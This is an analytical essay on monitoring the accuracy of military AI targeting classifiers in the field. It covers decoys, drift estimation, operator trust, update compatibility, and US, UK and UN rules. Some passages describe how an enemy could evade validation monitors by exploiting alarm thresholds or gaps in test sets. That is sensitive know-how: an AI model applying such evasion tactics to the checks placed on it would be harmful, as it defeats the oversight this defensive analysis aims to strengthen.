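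The same calculation would mislead a unit facing the painted trucks. Paint can lower the number of vehicles labeled hostile, just as an enemy withdrawal does, so the unit would conclude that fewer vehicles were hostile and that the classifier was working as well as before.

### The newest methods

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made these estimates much better in some settings. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that pick out targets among echoes from the sea. When the sea changed, error rates estimated from average confidence were off by 32 percentage points on average, and those from the thresholded method of Garg and colleagues were off by 27. Both methods were least accurate when the detector was failing badly and a warning mattered most.

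Their own method compares the mix of the detector's outputs with the mix of true labels in its training data. It calculates how much predicted probability would have to move between "target" and "no target" to make the two match, and uses this as an estimate of the error rate. When a version counted only the large movements, its estimate was within 2 points of the true error rate. When the detector had to choose among five classes, the estimates were off by an average of 6 points, compared with more than 30 for the confidence-based methods.

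In the decoy example, the classifier labelled 340 of 1,000 objects "hostile" when only 200 were. Someone who knew only the number of hostile objects could tell that at least 140 of the 1,000 labels, or 14 per cent, were wrong. The actual error rate was 18 per cent.

But the calculation depends on knowing the real share of hostile objects. Zang and colleagues take that share from the training data, so if the enemy brings up reinforcements, their method could count the extra targets as errors. They also acknowledge that it can miss errors that leave the overall proportions unchanged. Suppose the enemy uses paint and decoys together, so that the classifier misses 90 more real vehicles and wrongly labels 90 more harmless ones. It still produces 220 labels, as it did in testing, but only 90 are right.

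*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises earlier methods for relying only on the model under test, whose predictions are biased once conditions change, and adds a foundation model as a guide. Using a more broadly trained model is sensible, because two models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. But a decoy that fools people will probably fool both models, however broad the second one's training.

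*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) addresses the simpler question of whether a change is harmful at all. Its monitor also relies on disagreement between models, and is meant to ignore changes that don't hurt performance. It did well on image and medical datasets, though its detection rate varied between runs. Its guarantees hold only under certain assumptions.

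These tools are most useful for deciding which objects to check. A unit that can verify what three objects a week really are could pick two at random and one that the software flags as unfamiliar. It should keep the flagged cases out of the running score, because they are harder than average and would set off false alarms.

### Objections from the battlefield

A test set cannot include a threat that nobody has seen. Testers can try to anticipate new threats by building their own decoys, and the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial testing among its methods, but testers will not anticipate every threat. The random checks in the field can detect threats that nobody foresaw, but only after those threats have begun to work.

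The harm from that delay depends on what share of labels the unit checks. In the earlier example, the launcher crew had a good chance of detecting the new decoys within seven checks. If the crew checks one label in ten, those seven checks cover 70 labels, about 28 of them decoys. If it checks every second label, they cover 14 labels, about six of them decoys. Continuous validation can therefore limit the number of mistakes, though it cannot prevent the first ones.

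Ground truth is also scarce in war. Units can pool their results, and ten units making three checks a week each would collect 53 cases in less than two weeks. This works if they all face the same decoys. If only one unit faces them, and its accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent, the pooled accuracy falls only to 89 per cent and the running score keeps drifting down. Pooling therefore suits changes that spread along the whole front, and units need local checks to detect local changes.

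Links to forward units often fail. A crew could still keep a running score on paper, since it needs only addition, but the crew may be unable to send pictures to the test team or receive a corrected model. The problem is worse with one-way attack drones, which destroy any pictures they have not transmitted. If jamming cuts the video, the flights missing from the log are likely to be those over the best-defended targets, so the remaining flights may make the software look better than it is.

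An army could let a system's validation expire unless someone renews it, so that the system does not stay approved just because the test team has reported nothing. But if jamming blocked a renewal, the crew would lose software that still works, perhaps when they need it most. A milder rule would let the crew keep using the system after the expiry date but require a second source for each strike.

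An enemy may learn which vehicles and terrain the test set covers, for example from a captured manual, and concentrate on those it leaves out. Keeping the test set secret helps, as does choosing field checks at random, since nobody can then know in advance which objects the unit will inspect. An enemy who knew the alarm rule could still use decoys sparingly. With the test tuned to detect a fall to 80 per cent accuracy, the score tends to rise only when more than about 14.5 per cent of labels are wrong. An enemy who held the software's accuracy at 86 per cent might escape notice for months, although the labels would no longer be good enough for a strike that requires 90 per cent.

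Detecting a loss of accuracy in time therefore depends mainly on how fast a force can establish ground truth. To keep up with changes as quick as those in the Russian paint patterns, it might have to detect a fall from 90 to 80 per cent within a week. At the threshold of 3, that would take seven or eight random checks a day on the same kind of target. For the launcher crew's fall from 95 to 60 per cent, one check a day would usually be enough. Premise 4 is plausible for large falls and for forces with drones or analysts to spare for checking, but doubtful for small falls and for isolated units that seldom learn what they hit.

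## Whether telling operators changes what they do

Suppose the artillery unit's checks have worked, and a test team now knows that only 60 of every 100 "launcher" labels are right. The crew will keep striking decoys until someone changes how the crew responds to the labels. Premise 5 is that operators who learn of a fall in accuracy will adjust. To adjust well, the crew has to accept fewer wrong labels while still accepting most of the right ones.

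A message is most useful if it helps the crew tell right labels from wrong ones, because general distrust does not raise the share of strikes that hit launchers. If the crew rejects 35 of every 100 labels at random, it strikes 26 decoys instead of 40, but it also spares 21 real launchers, and still only 60 per cent of its strikes hit launchers. Suppose it learns instead that the decoys leave no tyre tracks, and on that basis rejects 30 decoys and five launchers. Of its remaining 65 strikes, 55 hit launchers, or 85 per cent.

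### Overall accuracy and live confidence

The simplest message is the new figure, 60 per cent. A commander can use it to decide whether to allow strikes on a label alone, but the crew can't use it to work out which labels to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, saw this limitation as one reason people misuse decision aids. They had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its current confidence and how it had changed over time.

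The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This is good evidence for premise 5, because the participants were professionals and the information changed what they did. However, a pilot can feel a response failing and try another, while a crew that has fired at a decoy can't take the shot back.

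Live confidence scores help only if they separate right labels from wrong ones. Suppose the launcher software gives half of its labels a high score and half a low one. If 90 per cent of the high-scoring labels and 30 per cent of the low-scoring ones are right, then 40 of every 100 labels are wrong. A crew with enough drone time to check 50 of every 100 labels can check the low-scoring half and catch 35 of those 40 errors. Without the scores, it would have to choose labels at random and would catch about 20. But good decoys also get high scores, and against them the crew would do no better with the scores than without them.

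People may also follow advice without much regard for its quality. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for diabetics before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. They changed 94 of 203 right answers to wrong ones after a wrong suggestion (46 per cent), and 200 of 481 wrong answers to right ones after a right suggestion (42 per cent). Participants who then saw the AI's confidence improved their accuracy significantly, but those who had to answer reflective questions from the AI did not. Each display had only 18 users, so the ranking of the displays is uncertain, but the results suggest that asking operators to think harder is no substitute for giving them useful evidence.

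### Warnings and cues

A unit can also warn operators when conditions fall outside those the system was tested in. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tried something similar with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either used the drone's automatic inspection or examined the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather, but only 50 per cent of the time once a thunderstorm began after six checkpoints. An indicator on the screen showed the drop, and participants knew from the instructions that people got about 75 per cent of the pictures right.

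Even so, participants who had only the indicator barely changed their behaviour. They inspected 15 per cent of the pictures themselves in good weather and 22 per cent in the storm, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lack of time does not explain this, because the researchers estimated that a participant who used automatic inspection until the storm had time to inspect 14 of the remaining 16 pictures by hand.

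Other participants also received a cue if they kept choosing automatic inspection in the storm. The most effective cue was a short message beside the button, "This choice might not be a good idea." In that group, manual inspections rose from 17 to 63 per cent. A red warning triangle, a falling tone and a cartoon drone with expressive eyes had smaller effects, with manual rates of 37 to 42 per cent in the storm. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked better because it referred to the person's choice, while the other cues were general warnings.

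The effect on accuracy is less certain. In the storm, the group with the message got 72 per cent of the pictures right, against 60 per cent for the group without cues, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. A gain of that size is still what the change in behaviour would lead one to expect. People who inspected by hand late in the storm were right about 88 per cent of the time, so the expected accuracy is

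0.22 × 88 + 0.78 × 50 ≈ 58 per cent without cues, and

0.63 × 88 + 0.37 × 50 ≈ 74 per cent with the message.

The difference may therefore have been non-significant more because the groups were small (28 and 29 people) than because the cue failed. A second measure, how well participants distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them, improved significantly.

This kind of cue depends on continuous validation. The software could detect over-reliance only because the researchers had set the drone's reliability themselves and assumed that people would do better in the storm. An army would need a current estimate of the system's accuracy and an estimate of how well its operators do alone. If the army didn't know about the new decoys, the cue would never appear.

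General warnings seem to do much less. When the prototype built by Ding and colleagues estimated that someone trusted the chatbot too much, it displayed the message "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." When this message was used on its own, estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 occasions. But estimated trust also stayed the same on 19 of 29 occasions when the prototype judged it to be calibrated, so much of this may be because trust tends to stay the same anyway. The study had no comparison group without warnings, so it cannot show how many people would have trusted the chatbot more without the message.

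Correcting the chatbot's answers worked better. The gap between trust and trustworthiness narrowed in all six cases where the prototype had detected too much trust and a researcher had the chatbot correct an answer. This was mainly because the estimate of trustworthiness rose, which the prototype's design guaranteed. Trust also rose in three of the six cases. The military equivalent would be to repair the classifier so that it deserves the trust its crew already has in it.

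### Why expectations stay the same

Feedback on single cases often leaves people's stated expectations unchanged. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who had worked with an AI on grammar, travel and picture questions. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI was right and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3 per cent of cases they gave the same number as before.

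They may still have learned something. Suppose an operator's experience is equivalent to seeing the AI get nine out of ten cases right, so the operator expects 90 per cent accuracy. By the usual rule for combining old and new evidence, one more success raises this to 10/11, or 91 per cent, and many people would still say 90. A failure lowers it to 9/11, or 82 per cent. Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their answer when the result differed more from what they had expected. They point out that rounding and hidden changes of mind would look the same in the data as a failure to learn.

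A validation report can combine many new cases into one surprising result, but a crew that averages those cases with the system's long good record will still expect too much of the system. If the report adds that all the new cases date from after the enemy brought in new decoys, the crew has a reason to set the old record aside.

Explaining a system's limits in advance is less reliable. Ventura and colleagues gave people different introductions to the skin-cancer classifier. One introduction showed that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could greatly change the result. Compared with the most basic introduction, it had a small and inconsistent effect on how well trust matched the classifier's performance. Examples of weak predictions had no more effect than examples of strong ones. The cases people then saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well they calibrated their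 trust in individual predictions, and the introductions explained only about 3 per cent more.

Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, possibly because participants never learned which predictions were right. A crew that rarely hears what it hit has much the same lack of feedback.

### Assistants that respond to trust

Software can also adapt to the operator's trust. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people to rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 cases. The participants who were doctors switched to 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

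The researchers then had the AI give reasons why it might be wrong, but only when a person's trust was above 8. In those cases, over-reliance fell by 10 to 23 per cent, depending on the task, and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 8 to 20 per cent. A forced pause of ten seconds also reduced over-reliance. Giving the reasons every time helped less, and with an overconfident AI, people whose trust was high did worse than they would have without them.

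These results are encouraging, but the AI was right only 71 per cent of the time, or 64 per cent in its overconfident version, so trust above 8 was usually too high. High trust is justified in a classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time. Software that raises doubts whenever it detects high trust could then lead operators to reject correct labels. The software should respond to the gap between trust and accuracy, which again requires a current measure of accuracy.

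The system also needs an estimate of how much the operator trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways to infer trust from people's behaviour, and none was accurate enough. Asking operators to rate their trust after every label may be practical for a doctor with 30 cases, but not for an analyst who gets a new label every four seconds.

### Training on real failures

The invented crew that learned to look for tyre tracks could adjust because it knew how the software failed. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) recommends teaching military operators about a system's limits throughout the year, as air forces do with aircrew. It also recommends teaching them how people come to trust machines too much, and argues from road safety research that people correct risky habits once they recognise them.

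Operators could also be trained to look for the errors themselves. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) proposes training in which people debug an AI system, partly because systems in use meet unfamiliar data on which their published accuracy may not hold. Such training might make operators more critical, but studying only mistakes could also make them trust the system too little. A fairer exercise would mix decoys with real launchers in roughly the proportions found at the front, and crews would learn the correct answer after each picture.

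Ventura and colleagues' result is a reason to expect little from a few examples in a briefing. But their participants saw only two examples and had no practice with feedback. The launcher crew would need to practise telling decoys from launchers by a visible difference, which a test team would first have to find.

### When an update makes the team worse

An update can harm a human-AI team even if it makes the software more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95 per cent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor keeps trusting its predictions for those patients, although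 they are now its least reliable.

The researchers tested this with a game in which online workers sorted 150 objects with an AI's help. A worker earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. A worker who sorted an object without the AI was always right but earned nothing. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, so a worker who accepted everything would break even (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16). To earn money, workers had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

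Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent. Workers earned more when the new version made errors only on some of the objects that the old one had got wrong, such as small blue squares. When it made errors on other objects, they earned less than workers whose AI had stayed at 80 per cent.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a worker has learned to avoid all 20 of the AI's errors in every 100 objects, and so earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents. The new version makes only 15 errors, but all of them are on objects the worker has learned to trust. If the worker keeps the same habits, earnings fall to 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents.

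Performance recovered as workers learned where the new version failed, but they had 75 more objects to learn from and saw the result for each one. A unit that can check three labels a week would need 25 weeks to see 75 results. On Maven's 90-day development cycle, the next version would arrive after about 13 weeks.

Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the earlier example, a drone's old software recognised 325 of 400 trucks and the new software recognised 345, but the new software recognised 30 fewer plain trucks, so its compatibility is at most 295/325, or 91 per cent. Real updates can score much lower. When the researchers used more data to retrain a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital, its accuracy improved but its compatibility was only 40 per cent.

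Developers can reduce the problem by adding an extra penalty during training for errors on cases the old version got right. This need not stop a classifier from learning about new decoys, because the old version got those wrong and the extra penalty doesn't apply to them. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could often gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more.

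Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses "update opacity" for the wider problem that users cannot tell how or why an update has changed a system. If a drone pilot sees a vehicle labelled hostile in March and an almost identical one labelled harmless in April, the newer label is not necessarily right. The same confusion can arise when a pilot moves between units that have each updated their own copy of the system on local data.

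Boeing's 737 MAX shows how dangerous a misunderstood change can be, although its software was not AI. As Christianson and colleagues recount, Boeing moved the engines, which changed how the aircraft flew, and wrote software to make it handle like an older 737. This let Boeing market the plane as an update and avoid the extensive pilot training a new aircraft would have required. Faulty sensor readings led the software to push two aircraft into repeated dives, and both crashed, killing everyone on board.

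A unit can prepare operators for an update by showing them the pictures on which the old and new versions differ most. In the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, people who saw such comparisons were better at rejecting harmful updates. Their final programs also scored higher, averaging 9.77 points against 8.11 in the group that received every update automatically.

### Withdrawing a function automatically

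Another option is to have the software, rather than the operator, respond to a validation alarm. It could stop marking launchers, or send a marked launcher to the guns only after a second source has confirmed it. This doesn't depend on changing anyone's trust, so it avoids the main weakness of premise 5.

Hiding doubtful outputs can be better than leaving people to judge them, but the evidence is mixed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its output adopted the wrong answers more often than not. Yet one form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model got right, and did not significantly change it on the other 76. People would have lost that gain if the software had hidden all its low-confidence outputs.

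The right restriction depends on the use. For a crew that needs 90 per cent certainty to strike, a fall in accuracy from 95 to 60 per cent is a good reason to require a second source. A ship's crew that should fire at anything with more than a 10 per cent chance of being a missile should still act on a label that is 60 per cent likely to be right, and could die if the software withheld it. Commanders therefore need to set the rule for each use in advance. If they let crews override the rule, crews' trust in the software matters again, because a crew that still thinks it is 95 per cent accurate may override the rule routinely.

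### Over-reliance on the word "validated"

Telling operators that a system has passed its checks could make them less careful. In a comparison of two advisers, West Point cadets more readily followed the one described as well tested, although it was no more accurate. Christianson and colleagues describe a similar effect in cars, where drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the vehicle in front. Later research found the link between safety measures and risk-taking less clear-cut than early work had suggested. Christianson and colleagues also argue that the regulator put too much trust in Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX software.

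If a crew checks less because a system has become more accurate, it can cancel out the improvement. Suppose 90 of every 100 labels are right, and a crew checks half of them before striking. It catches five of the ten errors and acts on the other five. Developers then raise accuracy to 95 per cent, the system passes validation, and the crew stops checking. It still acts on five errors. If new decoys then cut accuracy to 60 per cent, the crew will act on 40 errors, instead of the 20 it would have acted on if it still checked half the labels.

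The word "validated" would be more useful with a date, an accuracy rate and a list of conditions, such as "95 per cent on launchers in open country, checked on 3 May, before the new decoys". But operators may remember only that the system passed, so the unit also has to find out what they do with the information.

Christianson and colleagues propose monitoring operators' performance as well as the system's, as air forces monitor both aircrew and aircraft. In an exercise, a unit could give a crew 20 pictures of decoys and 20 of launchers, all labelled "launcher", and count how many of each the crew accepts. If the crew accepts 16 of the decoys, the unit knows that if the software starts mistaking more decoys for launchers, most of those errors will lead to wasted strikes. The test includes real launchers because a crew that rejected every label would get a perfect score on the decoys. It doesn't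 require ground truth from the battlefield, since the examiners know what each picture shows.

Repeating the exercise after a warning would show whether the warning had worked, though crews are likely to be more careful when they know they are being examined. Records of how often they accept the AI's labels in the field, and how long they take, could show whether they behave differently there.

### Warnings that operators stop reading

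Operators may ignore warnings that come too often. Suppose the software marks 1 per cent of pictures as unfamiliar in ordinary conditions and 8 per cent when conditions have changed. A unit that receives 1,000 pictures a day would get ten warnings on an ordinary day and 80 on a day when conditions have changed. If conditions change for one week in the year, the unit gets 560 warnings in that week and 3,570 in the other 51. Only about one warning in seven comes from the week that differs, so an analyst might reasonably learn to dismiss the warnings.

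The jump from 10 to 80 a day would still be easy to see, so the software could report the daily count to someone who watches for changes and warn the analyst only when it rises. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* explains that researchers studying cues also began to show reliability information selectively, because watching it constantly can add to people's workload.

Operators can also take a warning too seriously and reject correct labels, as the doctors with low trust did. Okamura and Yamada's experiment could not reveal this problem, because people did better than the drone throughout the storm, so every extra manual inspection was a good idea. A unit should therefore tell operators when a fault has been fixed and keep counting how many correct labels they reject. A message that names the problem, such as "launchers without tyre tracks may be decoys", also gives them less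 reason to distrust the system's other labels.

### Operators with no time and no other source

Some operators cannot use a warning, however well they understand it. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide, with poor information about other aircraft. A ten-second pause would use a sixth of that minute, and staff who must decide every 3.6 seconds could not pause that long. A drone pilot whose radio link has failed can no longer call off the attack.

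If following the system is such an operator's best option, doing so is not over-reliance, even at 60 per cent accuracy. But other people may have created that situation and may have time to change it. A commander who learns that accuracy has fallen can slow the pace of strikes, assign a second sensor or forbid drone attacks on targets that pilots cannot identify for themselves. At Dhahran, an instruction to restart the computer every eight hours would have been enough to prevent the failure.

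Premise 5 is therefore more plausible if the news goes to whoever can still change the decision and includes a specific action to take. That person is often a commander rather than the operator. Commanders can disregard warnings too, as they reportedly did with warnings about outdated target data before the strike on Minab, so a unit would also need to record who received a validation result and what they did about it.

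## What military rules require and what is done

Checking a fielded system takes people and equipment, and a unit at war will probably use both for something else unless it has orders to keep checking. Some military rules require these checks. The rules are strictest for weapons that can choose their own targets and looser for software such as Maven, which recommends targets to people. They are clearer about testing a system than about telling its operators the results.

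### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only what an operator has selected. Testing must show that both kinds work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive lists decoys among the possible causes of failure.

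After a weapon is fielded, testers must check that any change to it has not degraded its critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also arrange monitoring to detect when changes in the system or its "operational environment" call for more tests. This monitoring requirement covers drift, because new decoys change the environment even if nobody changes the software. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, who must verify before fielding that monitoring is in place. The deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need.

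The directive sets no accuracy threshold, number of checks or interval between them. A service that looked for changes once a year might comply, although the Russian paint patterns seem to have changed within days or weeks. The monitoring also has the narrow purpose of preventing "unintended engagements", in which troops use force against something they did not mean to target. A missile wasted on a decoy probably counts as one, but a launcher that the software misses does not, because nobody fires at it. Monitoring that meets the requirement could therefore overlook a loss of sensitivity like the one the painted trucks caused.

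Operators must have training in what the weapon can do. The services must review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits, including those caused by enemy action. The display must give "transparent feedback on system status". A crew could learn of a fall in accuracy through the training or the display, but the directive does not explicitly require anyone to tell operators about a measured decline. "System status" may mean only which functions are switched on, and the next training review could come months after the decoys appear.

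### Software that only recommends

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It covers a classifier that picks out targets for an armed drone, but may not cover the same classifier in a headquarters computer. The hypothetical artillery crew could therefore be unprotected, although a wrong "launcher" label wastes a strike in both cases.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, call for the Pentagon to close this gap. They think such software has escaped scrutiny because people assume it leaves human judgement intact. In their view, the software shapes the decision beforehand by determining which targets a person sees and in what order. Oliverio reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

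Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves such software, require auditable records, and have operators review every AI-generated target carefully at every stage. The records would make continuous validation much easier. If each review took ten minutes, the 340 targets a day of the Iran campaign would need about 57 hours of review a day for each stage, or seven analysts working eight-hour shifts. At the thousand decisions an hour that Army leaders hope for, each stage would need 167 analysts at any moment. Reviewers would still approve a decoy that fools people, so the unit would also have to measure accuracy.

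Some testing rules do apply to decision-support systems. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which the directive reprints, apply to the department's AI in general and call for testing and assurance "across their entire life cycles". The department's 2024 manual on testing AI and its 2025 guidebook cover drift more fully than the directive does, but they are about how to test, and the guidebook is only advice. Whether a gun crew learns the test results depends separately on training, displays and orders.

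According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team that will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) describes a House committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that support or materially influence planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. The extended policy would cover most of what Maven does, but it would not necessarily require notice to operators, because the existing policy, Directive 3000.09, has no explicit duty to notify them.

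### British policy

Britain avoided the problem of scope by writing one policy for all defence projects that include AI, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Its foreword gives decision support for planning as an example of such AI. The policy uses "must" for what staff are required to do and "should" for what is recommended.

The cover note to JSP 936 makes the policy less strict. It describes the policy as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools and frameworks were still in development. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement have to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. This is a reasonable way to introduce a demanding policy, but it means that a system can be in use before the checks on it are complete.

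British guidance covers performance after fielding. The guidance card *Principles into Practice* includes a monitoring stage in which staff regularly assess a system's performance, report malfunctions and act on what they find. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a guide for the ministry's suppliers that treats assurance as a cycle with continuing reviews. Regular assessment would cover drift if it used fresh cases from the field. The card's monitoring stage does not specify who should be told the results, so an engineer could respond by ordering a new model without telling the crew that the old one was failing.

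JSP 936 also makes named people responsible for ensuring that staff working with AI have suitable qualifications and experience. Such training and experience help operators understand a system in general, but a soldier who qualified in March would still need to be told separately about decoys that appeared in April.

Each major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence now has a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. These officers would be well placed to receive validation results because they oversee compliance and are not trying to meet a unit's weekly targets. Their appointment does not show how often anyone measures a fielded system's accuracy.

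### International texts

In 2023 the United States launched the legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls for testing and assurance throughout the life of military AI, including decision-support systems, and for processes such as monitoring to ensure that systems that keep learning do not lose critical safety features. It also calls for training personnel to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. These measures cover drift in general terms and prepare operators for it, but the declaration does not specifically commit states to telling operators when accuracy falls.

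A United Nations Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked from 2024 to 2026 on a text about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), defines these as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Maven falls outside this definition because a person decides whether to attack.

Under the December draft, states "should" test the weapons, including with realistic simulations, and train their operators, both before deployment and "as applicable throughout the entire life cycle". They should also take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The draft would have required a review of modifications that significantly affect targeting, but this would not help when the enemy changes and the software stays the same. Lifelong testing could reveal the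 resulting loss of accuracy, but the draft had no clause on telling operators about it.

A July 2026 draft was more demanding. The International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and singled out the provisions for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for adequately predictable and reliable targeting functions. A classifier tested only over desert would have trouble meeting that standard.

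The group adopted its final report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Austria's delegate complained afterwards that a few delegations had demanded last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The earlier drafts are therefore unreliable for the agreed wording on tests or automation bias. Another United Nations transcript records that Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations.

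JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States and Russia kept states from agreeing at a November conference to start negotiating a binding treaty. Russia had argued in September that existing law already applies in full and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

Hudson points out that existing law requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to verify targets, and to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military. A commander who knows that 40 of every 100 "launcher" labels are wrong would find it hard to defend a strike near civilians based on a label alone. If nobody has measured the decline in accuracy, the same commander can say that the software had passed its tests. The duty to verify probably has more effect on a force that validates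 its systems, which gives a careless force a reason not to measure the decline. An explicit duty to measure it would remove that advantage.

### What the Pentagon has done since 2025

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation is responsible for much of the work after weapons are fielded. The director's office sets standards for collecting data on these weapons and can direct new tests. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He described the cuts as removing duplicate work.

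The cuts leave fewer people to notice when a service has tested badly and to compare results across services. They do not prove that anyone tested less, because the armed services have their own test organisations.

The 30-day target for new models comes from the AI acceleration strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than fielding imperfect systems, and counts testing among the processes that can delay fielding. The retesting requirements in Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so Pentagon leaders can change them without asking Congress.

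Maven became a formal "program of record" in March, which gave it long-term status and was meant to secure its funding, according to Hudson. Steady funding could pay for a permanent team to check Maven's labels in the field. But the new status also makes Maven harder to do without. Several older systems are already gone, so a commander who learned that one of Maven's functions had become unreliable might have little to use in its place.

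Reports in September 2026 described a new Maven check for inconsistent target data as part of the changes after Minab. The check directly addresses outdated entries, but it does not measure how often Maven's own labels are correct.

The new check also needs validation. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 entries are out of date, and that the software flags eight of them along with 5 per cent of the others. Reviewers then examine about 58 entries instead of 1,000, but the other two outdated entries pass without a flag, and staff may now treat them as checked. If the software later begins to miss half of the outdated entries, the number of flags will fall only from about 58 to 55, and nobody will notice unless someone also examines a random sample of unflagged entries.

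*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an outside investigation with Airwars, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths would not show that the software caused it, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed. The Pentagon's supporters also have no published measurements that show an improvement.

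One case in the investigation shows how a good test score can mislead. During the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and badly wounded a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software had found a real vehicle, so this would count as a success in a test of vehicle detection. Validating the software for the commander's use would require measuring how often a vehicle detected near a raid is hostile.

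Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically suspend the system involved from comparable missions until an independent review has examined the data and the approvals. The idea comes from software companies that stop new releases when failures exceed an agreed limit. The rule would not require dozens of checked cases, but it would take effect only after people had died, and missiles wasted on rubber decoy launchers would never trigger it. Hudson also cites the Red Cross's broader recommendation to retest or suspend AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, which could also cover strikes on decoys.

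### The dispute over speed

People who want faster fielding argue that delay also costs lives. In *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026), executives from two defence companies discuss defence against drones, which can arrive in large numbers and leave seconds to respond. One of them, Colton Wood, warns that forces which do not adapt as the threat changes will "always be on [their] heels". Both companies have an interest in quick sales, but the argument does not depend on that. If an enemy repaints its trucks every few weeks, a model that spends three months in testing may be ready for paint schemes the enemy no longer uses.

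The other executive, Michael Hiatt, emphasises building operators' trust so that they will press the button in time. This is sensible if the weapon deserves that trust. But a force that replaces its models every month gives operators little experience of any one version, and if nobody has measured the new version's limits, instructors cannot teach those limits. Soldiers could then be asked to trust a weapon because its name is familiar, even though its software keeps changing.

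A rough calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose a unit receives 100 labels a week, and its current model gets 80 of them right. A new model has a three in four chance of getting 90 right and a one in four chance of getting only 60 right on this unit's targets. A 12-week test would reveal which. If the new model is the better one, waiting for the test costs 10 right labels a week, or 120 in all. If it is the worse one, fielding it at once costs 20 a week until someone notices. When that takes t weeks, the average gain from fielding it at once is

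0.75 × 120 − 0.25 × 20t = 90 − 5t right labels.

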